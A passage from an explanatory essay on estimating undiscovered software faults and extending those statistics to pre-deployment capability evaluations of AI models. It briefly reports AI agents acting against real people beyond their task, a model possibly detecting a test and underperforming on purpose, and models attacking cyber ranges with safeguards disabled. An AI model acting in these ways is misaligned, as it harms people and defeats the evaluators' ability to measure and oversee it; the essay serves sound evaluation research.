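A tester who assumes a constant rate would estimate it as n/T, or 0.5 faults per day, and expect hn/T discoveries. The table compares the two forecasts.

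| Further testing | Expected discoveries, fitted curve | Expected discoveries, constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 5 days | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 days | 2.4 | 5 |
| 20 days | 3.6 | 10 |
| 50 days | 4.6 | 25 |
| No end | 4.7 | infinite |

The fitted curve implies a total of 9.7 faults and the constant rate implies an infinite total, but their forecasts differ by less than half a fault over two days. Over 50 days, they differ by a factor of more than five.

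Actual counts vary around these averages. With a Poisson mean of 0.63, there is a 97% chance of at most two discoveries in the next two days. With a mean of 1.0, there is a 98% chance of at most three.

These ranges treat the rate as known, although it is poorly estimated from five discoveries. If the rate is constant, the tester can account for this uncertainty exactly. Suppose m more faults appear in the next h days. Each of the n + m discoveries then had probability h/(T + h) of falling in the later period, so the tester can use the binomial distribution to find which values of m would be surprisingly high. At the 95% level, the range for the next two days is still zero to three. For the next ten days it is zero to 12, compared with zero to nine from the simple Poisson calculation.

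The upper limit of 12 also holds if the discovery rate falls, whatever the shape of the decline, because a falling rate produces fewer discoveries. It does not hold if developers add code or testers start searching in a new way.

Rates are easier to estimate than totals because, as Lloyd and colleagues note, records that make the total look too high tend to make the detection rate look too low.

### Recording repeat finds

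Early in testing, many hard-to-find faults and a few easy ones can produce nearly the same pattern of first discoveries, but testers can estimate the detection rate from how often they find known faults again. By day 10, the testers had known about their five faults for 9, 8, 6, 4 and 1 days, a total of 28 fault-days. If they had two repeat finds in that time, the detection rate is about 2/28, or 0.07 per fault per day.

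When all faults are equally easy to find, the maximum likelihood exposure x is the solution of

x / (1 − e^(−x)) = total encounters ÷ distinct faults.

The estimated total is again n/(1 − e^(−x)). The model now uses only the counts, so the discovery times no longer affect the estimate. All four rows of the table have the same five discovery times.

| Repeat finds by day 10 | Fitted share found | Estimated total | Upper end of the 95% likelihood interval |
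|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | infinite | infinite |
| 1 | 31% | 16 | about 250 |
| 2 | 51% | 9.8 | about 50 |
| 7 | 88% | 5.7 | about 13 |

A single repeat rules out an infinite total, because testers would never find the same fault twice among infinitely many equally rare ones. But with only one or two repeats, the interval for the total is still very wide.

Testers can count a fault's repeats even after it is repaired. In the design that Lloyd and colleagues call recapture, or marking, developers repair the fault and insert a counter that records each later visit to it. Another design, seeding, adds a known number of artificial faults to the program. The share of these that testers find gives a separate estimate of the detection rate, provided the artificial faults are as hard to find as the real ones.

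The table gives theoretical standard errors from Lloyd and colleagues for 400 real faults at an exposure of 0.4, when testers can expect to have found a third of them. The last column is calculated from their formulas.

| Design | Standard error of the total | Expected failures during testing |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each fault when found | 248 | 132 |
| Remove, with 40 seeded faults | 89 | 145 |
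| Mark each fault when found | 66 | 160 |
| Mark, with 40 seeded faults | 56 | 176 |

Marking reduces the standard error by almost three-quarters but causes about 28 extra failures. Its estimate also remains valid if testing effort varies, as long as the variation affects known and unknown faults alike. The advantage disappears later in testing. If every failure costs the same to handle, Lloyd and colleagues prefer removal without seeding once testers have found about two-thirds of the faults.

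### The chance that the next find is new

Repeat counts also give an estimate of how likely the next encounter is to reveal a new fault. Suppose the testers met their five faults 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, making 12 encounters. Two of the faults came up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter is with a new fault is

faults met once ÷ total encounters = 2/12, or 17%.

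The reason is that if we set aside any one of the 12 encounters, its fault appears among the other 11 unless it is one of the two faults that came up once. The estimate assumes that future encounters come from the same kind of testing or use, but not that all faults have equal detection rates.

The estimate is of the chance that a user encounters an undiscovered fault, which can be small even when many such faults remain. Ten faults behind a rarely used menu put fewer users at risk than one on the sign-in screen. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) argue that this chance is more useful for a release decision than a count of remaining faults.

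The paper calls the estimate a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common faults and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of samples, so a tester who wants a 95% guarantee needs a wider margin.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) give a statistical upper bound on the chance that the next test of an AI system will reveal a new kind of failure. The bound holds even if developers check the result after every test and stop when they like. The researchers tried the method on records of about 5,000 coding-agent sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence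 that the next session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind of failure.

### A lower bound on the total

Anne Chao's estimator, known as Chao1, uses the same counts to estimate how many faults remain unseen. If f₁ faults came up once and f₂ came up twice in M encounters, it adds

((M − 1)/M) · f₁² / (2f₂)

to the number found. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, show how the main term follows from a Poisson distribution. If each fault comes up λ times on average, the expected number met once is λ times the number never met, and the expected number met twice is λ/2 times the number met once. Eliminating λ gives f₁²/(2f₂) unseen faults. When detection rates differ, there are usually more unseen faults than this, so the result serves as a lower bound.

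In the example, f₁ is 2 and f₂ is 1, so Chao1 gives 5 + 1.8, or 6.8 faults, with a standard deviation of 3.5. If no fault had come up exactly twice, the fraction f₁²/(2f₂) would be undefined, and *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* replaces it with f₁(f₁ − 1)/2.

Small counts make Chao1 sensitive to filing errors. Suppose a tester mistakenly records the fifth encounter with the most common fault as a new fault. The record now has six faults, three of them encountered only once, and the estimate rises from 6.8 to 10.1.

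The bound applies to the expected value, so an individual estimate can be too high even with a great deal of data. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, used Chao1 to estimate the number of distinct paths through an image-processing library. The data came from fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the tool had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370. Twelve hours later the estimate had fallen to about 5,200, and by the end of a week the tool had found 5,392 paths.

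The Good–Turing estimate was informative at the same 12-hour point. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million inputs gives a rate of one new path per 142,000 inputs, or about one every minute and a half.

Chao1 estimates can fall far below the true total when the sample is small. In Schmitz and Rahmann's tests, simple estimators that rely on species seen once tended to underestimate the total when the sample covered only 1% to 5% of a varied population.

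Repeat counts can also forecast new discoveries over a stated period. If r is the ratio of future effort to past effort, the Good–Toulmin estimate is

r·f₁ − r²·f₂ + r³·f₃ − …

For the five faults in the example, the estimator gives 0.4 new faults over the next two days, 3 over the next ten, and 40 over the next twenty. The last estimate is so large because the powers of r magnify the chance variation in the counts. Eriksson recommends the estimator for periods no longer than the original test and considers it unusable for much longer ones.

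### How much the repeats reveal

Derek Jones, who writes the software engineering blog Shape of Code, spent years collecting the dates on which faults were first reported and concluded that these dates cannot distinguish between the possible models. In *Estimating the number of distinct faults in a program* (2018), Jones argued that predicting the total requires counting every encounter with every fault, including repeats.

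In *Predicting reports of new faults by counting past reports* (2026), Jones was much less hopeful. This post models N faults whose detection rates come from an exponential distribution, so that a few faults are common and many are rare. Between the kth new fault and the next, the expected number of repeats is

k(2N − k − 1) / [(N − k)(N − k − 1)].

With 100 faults, the mean number of repeats between new faults is 1.0 after testers have found 30 and 3.0 after they have found 50. But at 50 the standard deviation is 3.6, larger than the mean. Jones concluded that the number of repeats varies too much to usefully narrow down N, the total number of faults.

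The 2026 result holds for a single gap between new faults, but it does not overturn the 2018 argument, because a tester can add up the repeats from the whole record. In Jones's model, if testing has found k distinct faults and R total repeats, the estimated total number of faults is about k + k²/R. Fifty distinct faults and 50 repeats give an estimate of 100. If the true total is 100, that estimate has a standard error of about 14 at this stage of testing.

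The choice of model is then a larger source of error. With the same 50 faults and 50 repeats, a model that assumes equal detection rates would give a total of 63 instead of 100. If 25 faults had been found once and 12 or 13 twice, as Jones's model predicts, Chao1 would give about 75. Repeat counts help distinguish the number of faults from their average detection rate, but they cannot fully show how many faults are much rarer than the ones already found.

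Public bug reports also leave out many repeats. Jones found that about 7% of reports for the KDE desktop software were duplicates, but reporting systems often show users similar existing reports to discourage them from filing another. Missing repeats make the program appear to have more undiscovered faults than it does.

### Counting what a language model knows

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied this kind of estimate to language models, treating each theorem or disease a model can name as a species. They asked nine models 30,000 times for 20 theorems and 3,000 times for 50 diseases. They checked the answers against reference sources, merged different names for the same item and counted how often each item appeared. They then used a smoothed Good–Toulmin estimator to predict how many new items would appear in 100 times as many queries.

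| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o but had a lower estimated total, because a larger share of GPT-4o's theorems were rare in its answers.

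The evidence for the method covers much shorter forecasts. Li, Xin and colleagues held back part of their data and predicted it accurately from the rest when the held-back part was up to three times as large. Eriksson describes theoretical results showing that, without further assumptions, the longest reliable forecast grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. These results do not give an exact cut-off, but the logarithm of 600,000 requested theorems is about 13, far below 100.

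The estimates level off when extended to about 80 times the original queries, but the formula would level off regardless of the models' knowledge, so this is not evidence that their knowledge is running out. The formula uses only items seen up to a chosen number of times, often eight. With a limit of eight, the weights on these counts settle as the forecast gets longer, and the estimate approaches 8 times the number of items seen once, minus 28 times the number seen twice, and so on.

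The estimated total also depends on the prompt, since clearer instructions and requests for more items raised both the number of items seen and the estimate. Li, Xin and colleagues acknowledge that naming a theorem is different from understanding it.

### Success over many attempts

Evaluators make a related forecast for tasks they already know about. They let a model try each task a few times, then predict pass@k, the share of tasks it would solve at least once in k attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the hardest tasks determine how pass@k grows when k is large. If success chances across tasks follow a beta distribution with first parameter α, the share still unsolved falls in proportion to k^(−α), and α depends on how many tasks have a chance of success close to zero.

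Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit a beta distribution directly to the successes and failures and make more attempts at the hardest tasks. On published data with 10,000 attempts per task, their forecasts were closer to the true success rates than those of two older methods, one of which sometimes predicted that a model would solve more than 100% of the tasks.

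The forecast still depends on how accurately the beta distribution describes tasks that the model has never solved. If a task has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt, the model has a 98% chance of failing all 16 attempts, so 16 failures barely distinguish such a task from an impossible one. Over 1,000 attempts, however, the model has a 63% chance of solving the 1-in-1,000 task at least once.

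Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that this is a general limit. The results of n attempts per task determine pass@k for k up to n, but usually not for larger k, even with an unlimited number of tasks. They used some of the same published data to calculate every failure rate at 1,000 attempts that is compatible with the results of 16 or 64.

| Model and task set | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
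|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama 3 70B, CodeContests | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

More attempts per task narrow the range greatly here, but these ranges leave out the chance error from having only 127 to 140 tasks, so a real evaluation would be less certain. In one case, the beta distribution fitted to 64 attempts on the GSM8K maths problems predicted that 0.001% would remain unsolved, about 200 times too few.

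Evaluators can learn more from each prompt by measuring its probability of producing a behaviour, instead of recording only whether the behaviour occurred. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in a small sample of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes users will send the same mix of prompts as the evaluators. It also forecasts only behaviours the evaluators have already chosen to measure, so it cannot show how many others they have missed.

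### Borrowing a detection rate

If none of these extra measurements exist, testers can still get a finite total by taking the detection rate from a similar system or an earlier round of testing. Lloyd and colleagues suggest using an earlier round, because they see no reason for the rate to change between rounds. But the rate can fall when some faults are easier to detect than others, because earlier rounds tend to remove the easy faults and leave the hard ones.

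With b fixed in advance, the estimated total is n/(1 − e^(−bT)). The table gives this estimate for the five discoveries in ten days. The intervals for the expected total account for chance variation in the number found, but not for error in the borrowed value of b.

| Borrowed rate b, per day | Estimated total | 95% interval | Expected repeat finds by day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53 | 17 to 123 | 0.3 |
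| 0.05 | 12.7 | 4.1 to 30 | 1.4 |
| 0.10 | 7.9 | 2.6 to 18 | 2.8 |
| 0.20 | 5.8 | 1.9 to 13 | 5.6 |

Every interval is finite, but the choice of b changes the estimate by a factor of nine. The discovery times no longer affect the estimated total, and they barely distinguish between the rates. Given five discoveries, the recorded times are at least 73% as probable under each of these rates as under the best-fitting one.

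Repeat finds would be a much better check. If b were 0.20, the testers should have found known faults again between five and six times by day 10. The chance of seeing no repeats by then would be only 0.4% if b were 0.20, but 76% if b were 0.01.

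## Capability discoveries in a pre-deployment evaluation

Before an AI company releases a model, evaluators try to find out what it can do, especially anything dangerous. In a process called elicitation, they vary the prompts, give the model tools, let it work for longer, and sometimes train it further. As they try harder, the model may do things it had not done in earlier tests, such as breaking into a simulated company network or acting against people outside the test. The first time it does each of these things is a discovery.

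A discovery curve for a model plots capabilities found against hours of elicitation, rather than faults found against hours of testing. The expected total is the number of distinct capabilities that unlimited elicitation of the same kind would reveal. If that total is nine and evaluators have found seven, the public will discover about two more.

### Where capabilities differ from faults

Developers repair a fault once it is found, but a capability usually stays in the model, so evaluators can encounter it again. These later encounters do not change the discovery curve, which depends only on when each capability was first found. But evaluators can count them to get a separate estimate of the detection rate.

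Successes in deliberate reruns do not count as repeat finds in this sense. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to attack. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a range named Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. That 30% is the success rate on a task AISI had already designed. The detection rate, which is how often a general search would come across the capability, could be far lower.

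By the same figures, a model can have a capability and still fail to show it. If it succeeds 30% of the time, there is a 17% chance that five attempts all fail.

Capabilities also have no natural unit. Stealing a password in two different ways could count as one capability or two, and dividing capabilities more finely raises both the count and the estimated total. For AI systems, Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it.

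Finally, the model may change during the evaluation. No model had completed Cooling Tower before AISI received the newer version of Mythos Preview. Hours spent testing the older version are weak evidence about the newer one, so each version needs its own discovery record. Faghani (2026) argues similarly in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* that growth models suit stable software programs better than ones that developers update continuously.

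### What published evaluations count

No published capability evaluation appears to have fitted a reliability growth curve to its discoveries. The closest precedents concern other kinds of failure. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) fits growth models to failure counts from AI systems, and the models include a parameter for the number of failures that infinite testing would reveal. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of this type in which researchers attacked an image classifier with altered pictures and counted its mistakes over rounds of retraining.

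Those counts record mistakes, many of them alike, rather than distinct capabilities. The DR-AIR study also judged its models by fitting them to 90% of the data and predicting the remaining 10%. Success on that test would support a short forecast but not an estimated total. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) instead applies Good–Turing estimation to conditions that a deployed system will meet but that its data covered too thinly.

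Government institutes report small numbers of discoveries. Besides Cooling Tower, the newer Mythos Preview completed a 32-step range named The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. AISI had only these two ranges at the time. Its larger suite of narrow cyber tasks included only six that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

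The most recent result is also a single discovery. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI had planted no route into the range's network, so the models found their own attack paths.

AISI gives the number of attempts on its two older ranges and the budget for each attempt in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A discovery curve for the whole evaluation would also need a chronological record of the effort spent on designing tests and on failed approaches, up to each first success.

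Other reports give a success rate on a fixed list of tasks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American assessment, includes 95% intervals for how often models turned a given vulnerability into a working attack. These intervals cover only performance on the chosen tasks, so they do not bound what else the model can do.

Red-team reports, which describe deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, often omit how much effort the search took. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations at Microsoft. Its case studies follow a format that covers the system, attacker, technique, weakness and impact, but not how long the team had searched. One of the paper's main lessons is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, which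 is hard to reconcile with a finite total number of faults.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviews nine technical reports and system cards that AI companies published between 2023 and 2025. Only one result in all nine documents included the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

### Larger budgets, more solved tasks

The best public data on growing effort come from tests that raise the token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran models far beyond the usual token limits on several sets of tasks. They made five attempts at each task and recorded how many tokens a model had used when it first succeeded. The table shows the average gain beyond the largest budget in common use.

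| Task set | Usual budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Extra tokens therefore help a lot on some tasks, including cyber tasks, and hardly at all on others. On 71 cyber tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

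The test for "still improving" was lenient. A model passed if, over the final doubling of the budget, its success rate rose by the equivalent of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase. With 355 attempts per model, two additional successes in that final doubling were enough to pass. One model passing would mean little, but all ten passing is much harder to attribute to luck.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives a more direct measure. About 8% of the tasks in its test were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On a suite of 71 tasks, that would be about six late discoveries that an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would miss.

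Running more attempts cannot make up for attempts that are too short. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator could make a thousand attempts of 10 million tokens each, ten billion in total, and probably never see a model complete it. In the growth model, the detection rate for that capability is close to zero under a 10-million-token limit, regardless of total effort.

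AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. Such a curve slows steadily but never levels off, and unequal detection rates can produce it. Suppose new capabilities followed that pattern, appearing at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 million tokens in an evaluation that stopped at 50 million. The discovery rate would decline clearly enough for the Goel–Okumoto model to give a precise estimate of the total, 6.07, with a 95% likelihood interval ending at about 12. That estimate would be wrong if the pattern continued, because a seventh capability would appear at 64 million tokens, an eighth at 128 million, and so on without end.

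Evidence suggests that real curves level off. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance stopped rising beyond some token budget in every release period it examined, although the largest useful budget grew over time. The two findings can both be true if the plateau for recent models on cyber tasks lies beyond 50 million tokens. An evaluator would still have to test budgets beyond the start of the plateau to locate it.

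A fixed suite has a great advantage over an open search because its total number of tasks is known. If a model has solved 50 of 71 tasks, it can solve at most 21 more. But this limit excludes any capability that nobody wrote a task for.

### Seven capabilities in 400 hours

In this invented example, evaluators spend 400 hours on an open search and find seven capabilities, at hours 20, 45, 90, 130, 190, 260 and 350. The counts for each successive 100 hours are 3, 2, 1 and 1. Each wait but one is longer than the wait before it, and most people would say the search was running out of capabilities to find.

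The mean discovery time is hour 155, or 0.3875 of the total effort. This gives a fitted exposure of 1.39, at which the evaluators have found 75% of the expected total. Dividing the seven capabilities found by 0.75 gives an estimated total of 9.3, so about two remain.

However, the likelihood interval has no upper limit. The test statistic for a declining discovery rate is 1.08, well below the 3.84 needed to rule out a constant rate. The record is 58% as probable under an infinite total as under the best-fitting total.

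The table shows how the estimates change after one more discovery, or after 100 more hours without one. The Jelinski–Moranda column gives estimates of the actual total, not the expected total.

| Record | Found | Goel–Okumoto total | Jelinski–Moranda total | Test value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 400 | 7 | 9.3 | 7 | 1.08 |
| Hour 400, with an eighth found at hour 395 | 8 | 22 | 11 | 0.14 |
| Hour 500, nothing more found | 7 | 7.6 | 7 | 3.18 |

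A single discovery five hours before the end of the evaluation raises the Goel–Okumoto estimate of undiscovered capabilities from two to fourteen, and the Jelinski–Moranda estimate from zero to three.

The number of discoveries in the next 100 hours is less uncertain. The expected number is 0.7 if the original fit is right and 1.75 if the rate is constant. Allowing for error in the estimate of the constant rate, the 95% range is zero to five, as long as the elicitation method stays the same.

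### Saying that most capabilities are known

The fit puts the share of capabilities found at 75%, which an evaluator could read as evidence that "most capabilities have been found". With the eighth discovery, the share would have been 36%. A safety report should not present a statement as a finding if one event in the last five hours could reverse it.

The wording also omits that the total covers only what these tools and budgets can reach. For a team that capped its attempts at 10 million tokens, the total would not include The Last Ones.

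The evaluators could defend the narrower statement that they found seven capabilities in 400 hours, one of them in the last 100, and that the same methods would probably reveal no more than five others in the next 100. This is less reassuring, but readers can check it against the results of further testing.

### Stopping when discoveries pause

Instead of estimating the total, evaluators may prefer to stop after a long period without a discovery, such as 100 hours. If discoveries came at a constant rate of seven per 400 hours, each wait would have a 17% chance of lasting that long, and there would be a 74% chance that at least one of the first seven waits did. The rule would therefore usually end the evaluation before the seventh discovery, even if the supply of undiscovered capabilities were unlimited.

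A longer pause is better evidence. In the example, the upper end of the interval for the total would become finite at about hour 530, after 180 hours without a discovery. That result would still depend on every capability being equally easy to find. At hour 350, the evaluators also could not have known how long the wait would be.

A pause in discoveries can also mean that the method has reached its limit. Before concluding that no capabilities are left to find, evaluators can raise the token budget or try a different approach. This is more useful than waiting because it changes what is most likely limiting discoveries. AISI plans to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing with more compute. Such checks need not be expensive. AISI's average cyber attempt at a 50-million-token limit cost about $10, so five attempts at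 each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,500.

However, the check relies on small counts, so it can miss a real increase. If raising the budget to its limit would produce three more successes in 355 attempts on average, there is still a 20% chance of seeing one or none. The curve would then look flat by the standard McFadyen and colleagues used.

### Counting milestones

If seven discoveries are too few, evaluators might count smaller steps. The Last Ones has 32 milestones, so a model that completes it could supply 32 data points instead of one.

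The milestones depend on one another, but the growth model assumes that each item's discovery time is independent of the others. If an AI model cannot get past step 12, the evaluation cannot test whether it could do step 20, and a model that finds a way past may complete several steps at once. McFadyen and colleagues treat the whole range as a single task and for that reason leave it out of their task-by-task analysis.

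Linked milestones make the estimate look more precise without adding information. Suppose each of the seven capabilities in the example consists of four steps, and the model always shows all four together. There are now 28 discoveries with the same mean time. The fitted share found is still 75%, and the estimated total is 37 steps, four times the earlier 9.3. The test value also rises fourfold, to 4.32. This is above the 3.84 threshold, so the interval now has an upper end, at roughly 370 steps.

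Kaur recommends a standard correction for clustered prompts that also shows what has gone wrong here. If items come in groups of m with a correlation of ρ within each group, divide the count by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With four identical steps, m is 4 and ρ is 1, so the 28 steps count as 28/4, or seven, independent steps. The same correction brings the test value back below 3.84 if ρ is more than about 0.04. The correction is only approximate, but milestones in a single attack are surely more strongly correlated than that.

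Evaluators would benefit from testing small capabilities independently. For example, they could test whether a model can find a vulnerability, write an attack and hide its traces, starting each test from a prepared position so that failing one does not block the next. The estimated total would then be the number of small skills, and someone would still have to judge what a model could do by combining them.

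### Pooling models and borrowing rates

Combining evaluations of several models is another way to get more data. If evaluations of four models each produced the record in the example, and the models all shared one detection rate, the combined test value would again be 4.32. This time the extra evidence would be real, as long as the models did share a detection rate.

Published results suggest that rates differ widely. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models attack the same vulnerable server 100 times each. They fully exploited it in 85, 61, 56 and 25 runs. Without being told to, two of the models often tried a password found in one service on another, in 57% and 49% of runs, while the other two never did. Erdem warns that the set-ups differed in how much of the conversation each model could see and how many steps it took, so some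 of the contrast may come from the test rather than the models. A pooled rate would be misleading in either case.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. For instance, a rate that counts the best of several tries is not comparable with one from single tries. Pooling rates also assumes that the underlying rates are equal.

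A hierarchical model is a compromise between full pooling and no pooling. It gives each AI model its own rate but pulls poorly measured rates towards the group average. AISI has published a method of this kind, HiBayES, for evaluations of language models, and it would suit this problem better than a single shared rate. With only three or four earlier models, however, the data would barely show how far a new model's rate might be from the average, and the upper limit depends on that distance.

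The order of testing also distorts the estimate. Evaluators will sensibly start with the prompts and tools that worked on the previous model, which reveal the capabilities the two models share within hours. Finding anything else requires new ideas, so discoveries then slow sharply, no matter how many new capabilities the model has.

Evaluators could instead use the detection rate from an earlier model. In the example, if that rate were half the fitted rate, the estimated total would rise from 9.3 to 14. If it were twice the fitted rate, the estimate would fall to 7.5.

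The differences between generations may be larger than that. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more of the cyber tasks and generally used fewer tokens on those they solved. But AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. For the capabilities that matter most, there may be no earlier rate to use. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

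### Looking only for the worst capability

Some evaluators would say that the total does not matter, because one capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, outweighs all the others. This objection is fair, and searching for one named capability can produce much stronger evidence than a discovery curve.

Kaur works out how strong. Let q₁ be the chance that an elicitation campaign produces the harmful result if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance if the model is acceptable. When n independent campaigns all find nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by

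[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one clean campaign divides the odds by nine. An evaluator who began at 50% would move to 10%, then to about 1% after a second clean campaign. If q₀ is 0.85, a clean campaign lowers 50% only to 40%, because the procedure nearly always reports harm and its rare failures to do so are weak evidence about the model. Kaur chose these values for illustration and did not take them from a real procedure.

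To measure q₁, evaluators must run the procedure on a model known to have the capability. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. The measured q₁ would also be too high if the model under evaluation detected the test and deliberately underperformed.

The campaigns must also be independent. An expert who sends a hundred prompts and chooses each one based on the last reply has run one trial. By that standard, a 400-hour search that a single team adapts throughout is also one trial.

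A fixed set of independent prompts gives more trials but can easily miss rare harms. If the model produces a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100, it takes 299 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no harmful answers below 5%. At 1 in 10,000, it takes 29,956. Kaur concludes that clean results are good evidence about common harms, but that developers should look for other kinds of evidence about the rarest ones instead of using larger benchmarks.

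None of this covers a dangerous capability that nobody has thought to name. To find one, evaluators must return to an open search, and the seven capabilities already found are a poor guide to how severe the eighth will be. AISI found that models need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. If the most dangerous capabilities involve the longest tasks, they will tend to appear last. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own method. It bounds the chance of a new failure, but no amount of sampling bounds the expected harm, because an event too rare for testing to detect can still do unlimited damage.

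### What to record

A report that draws no conclusion about the total can still support later analysis, but it must record the effort spent before each discovery, including work that led nowhere, and the limit on each attempt. Without the limit, a reader cannot tell whether an attempt failed because the model was weak or because the test was too short. AISI observes that some organisations now publish their limits but that the practice is not yet consistent.

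A discovery record also needs to include lost effort. In Erdem's experiment, 39 of the 100 runs with one model ended early because the provider's servers were overloaded. An earlier draft had counted those server errors as safety refusals by the model. The same mistake in a discovery record would make an outage look like a period of testing with few or no discoveries.

Logging repeat finds of known capabilities takes little effort. If the fit in the example were right, there should have been about six repeats by hour 400. One repeat would suggest a total of about 29 capabilities, and twenty would suggest just over seven. Evaluators should list repeat finds separately from deliberate reruns to confirm a result. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) already reports both the number of distinct confirmed vulnerabilities found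 per unit of time and whether each can be triggered again in independent trials.

Counts also need a stated unit. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 2, whose model card reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but the card doesn't include enough information to calculate the rate per response.

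The evaluation record should give the hour of each change in method. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes such a change. In a small number of runs, agents with internet access had acted against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming. Agents now have fewer opportunities to behave that way, so a fall in such incidents would not by itself show that newer models are less inclined to cause them.
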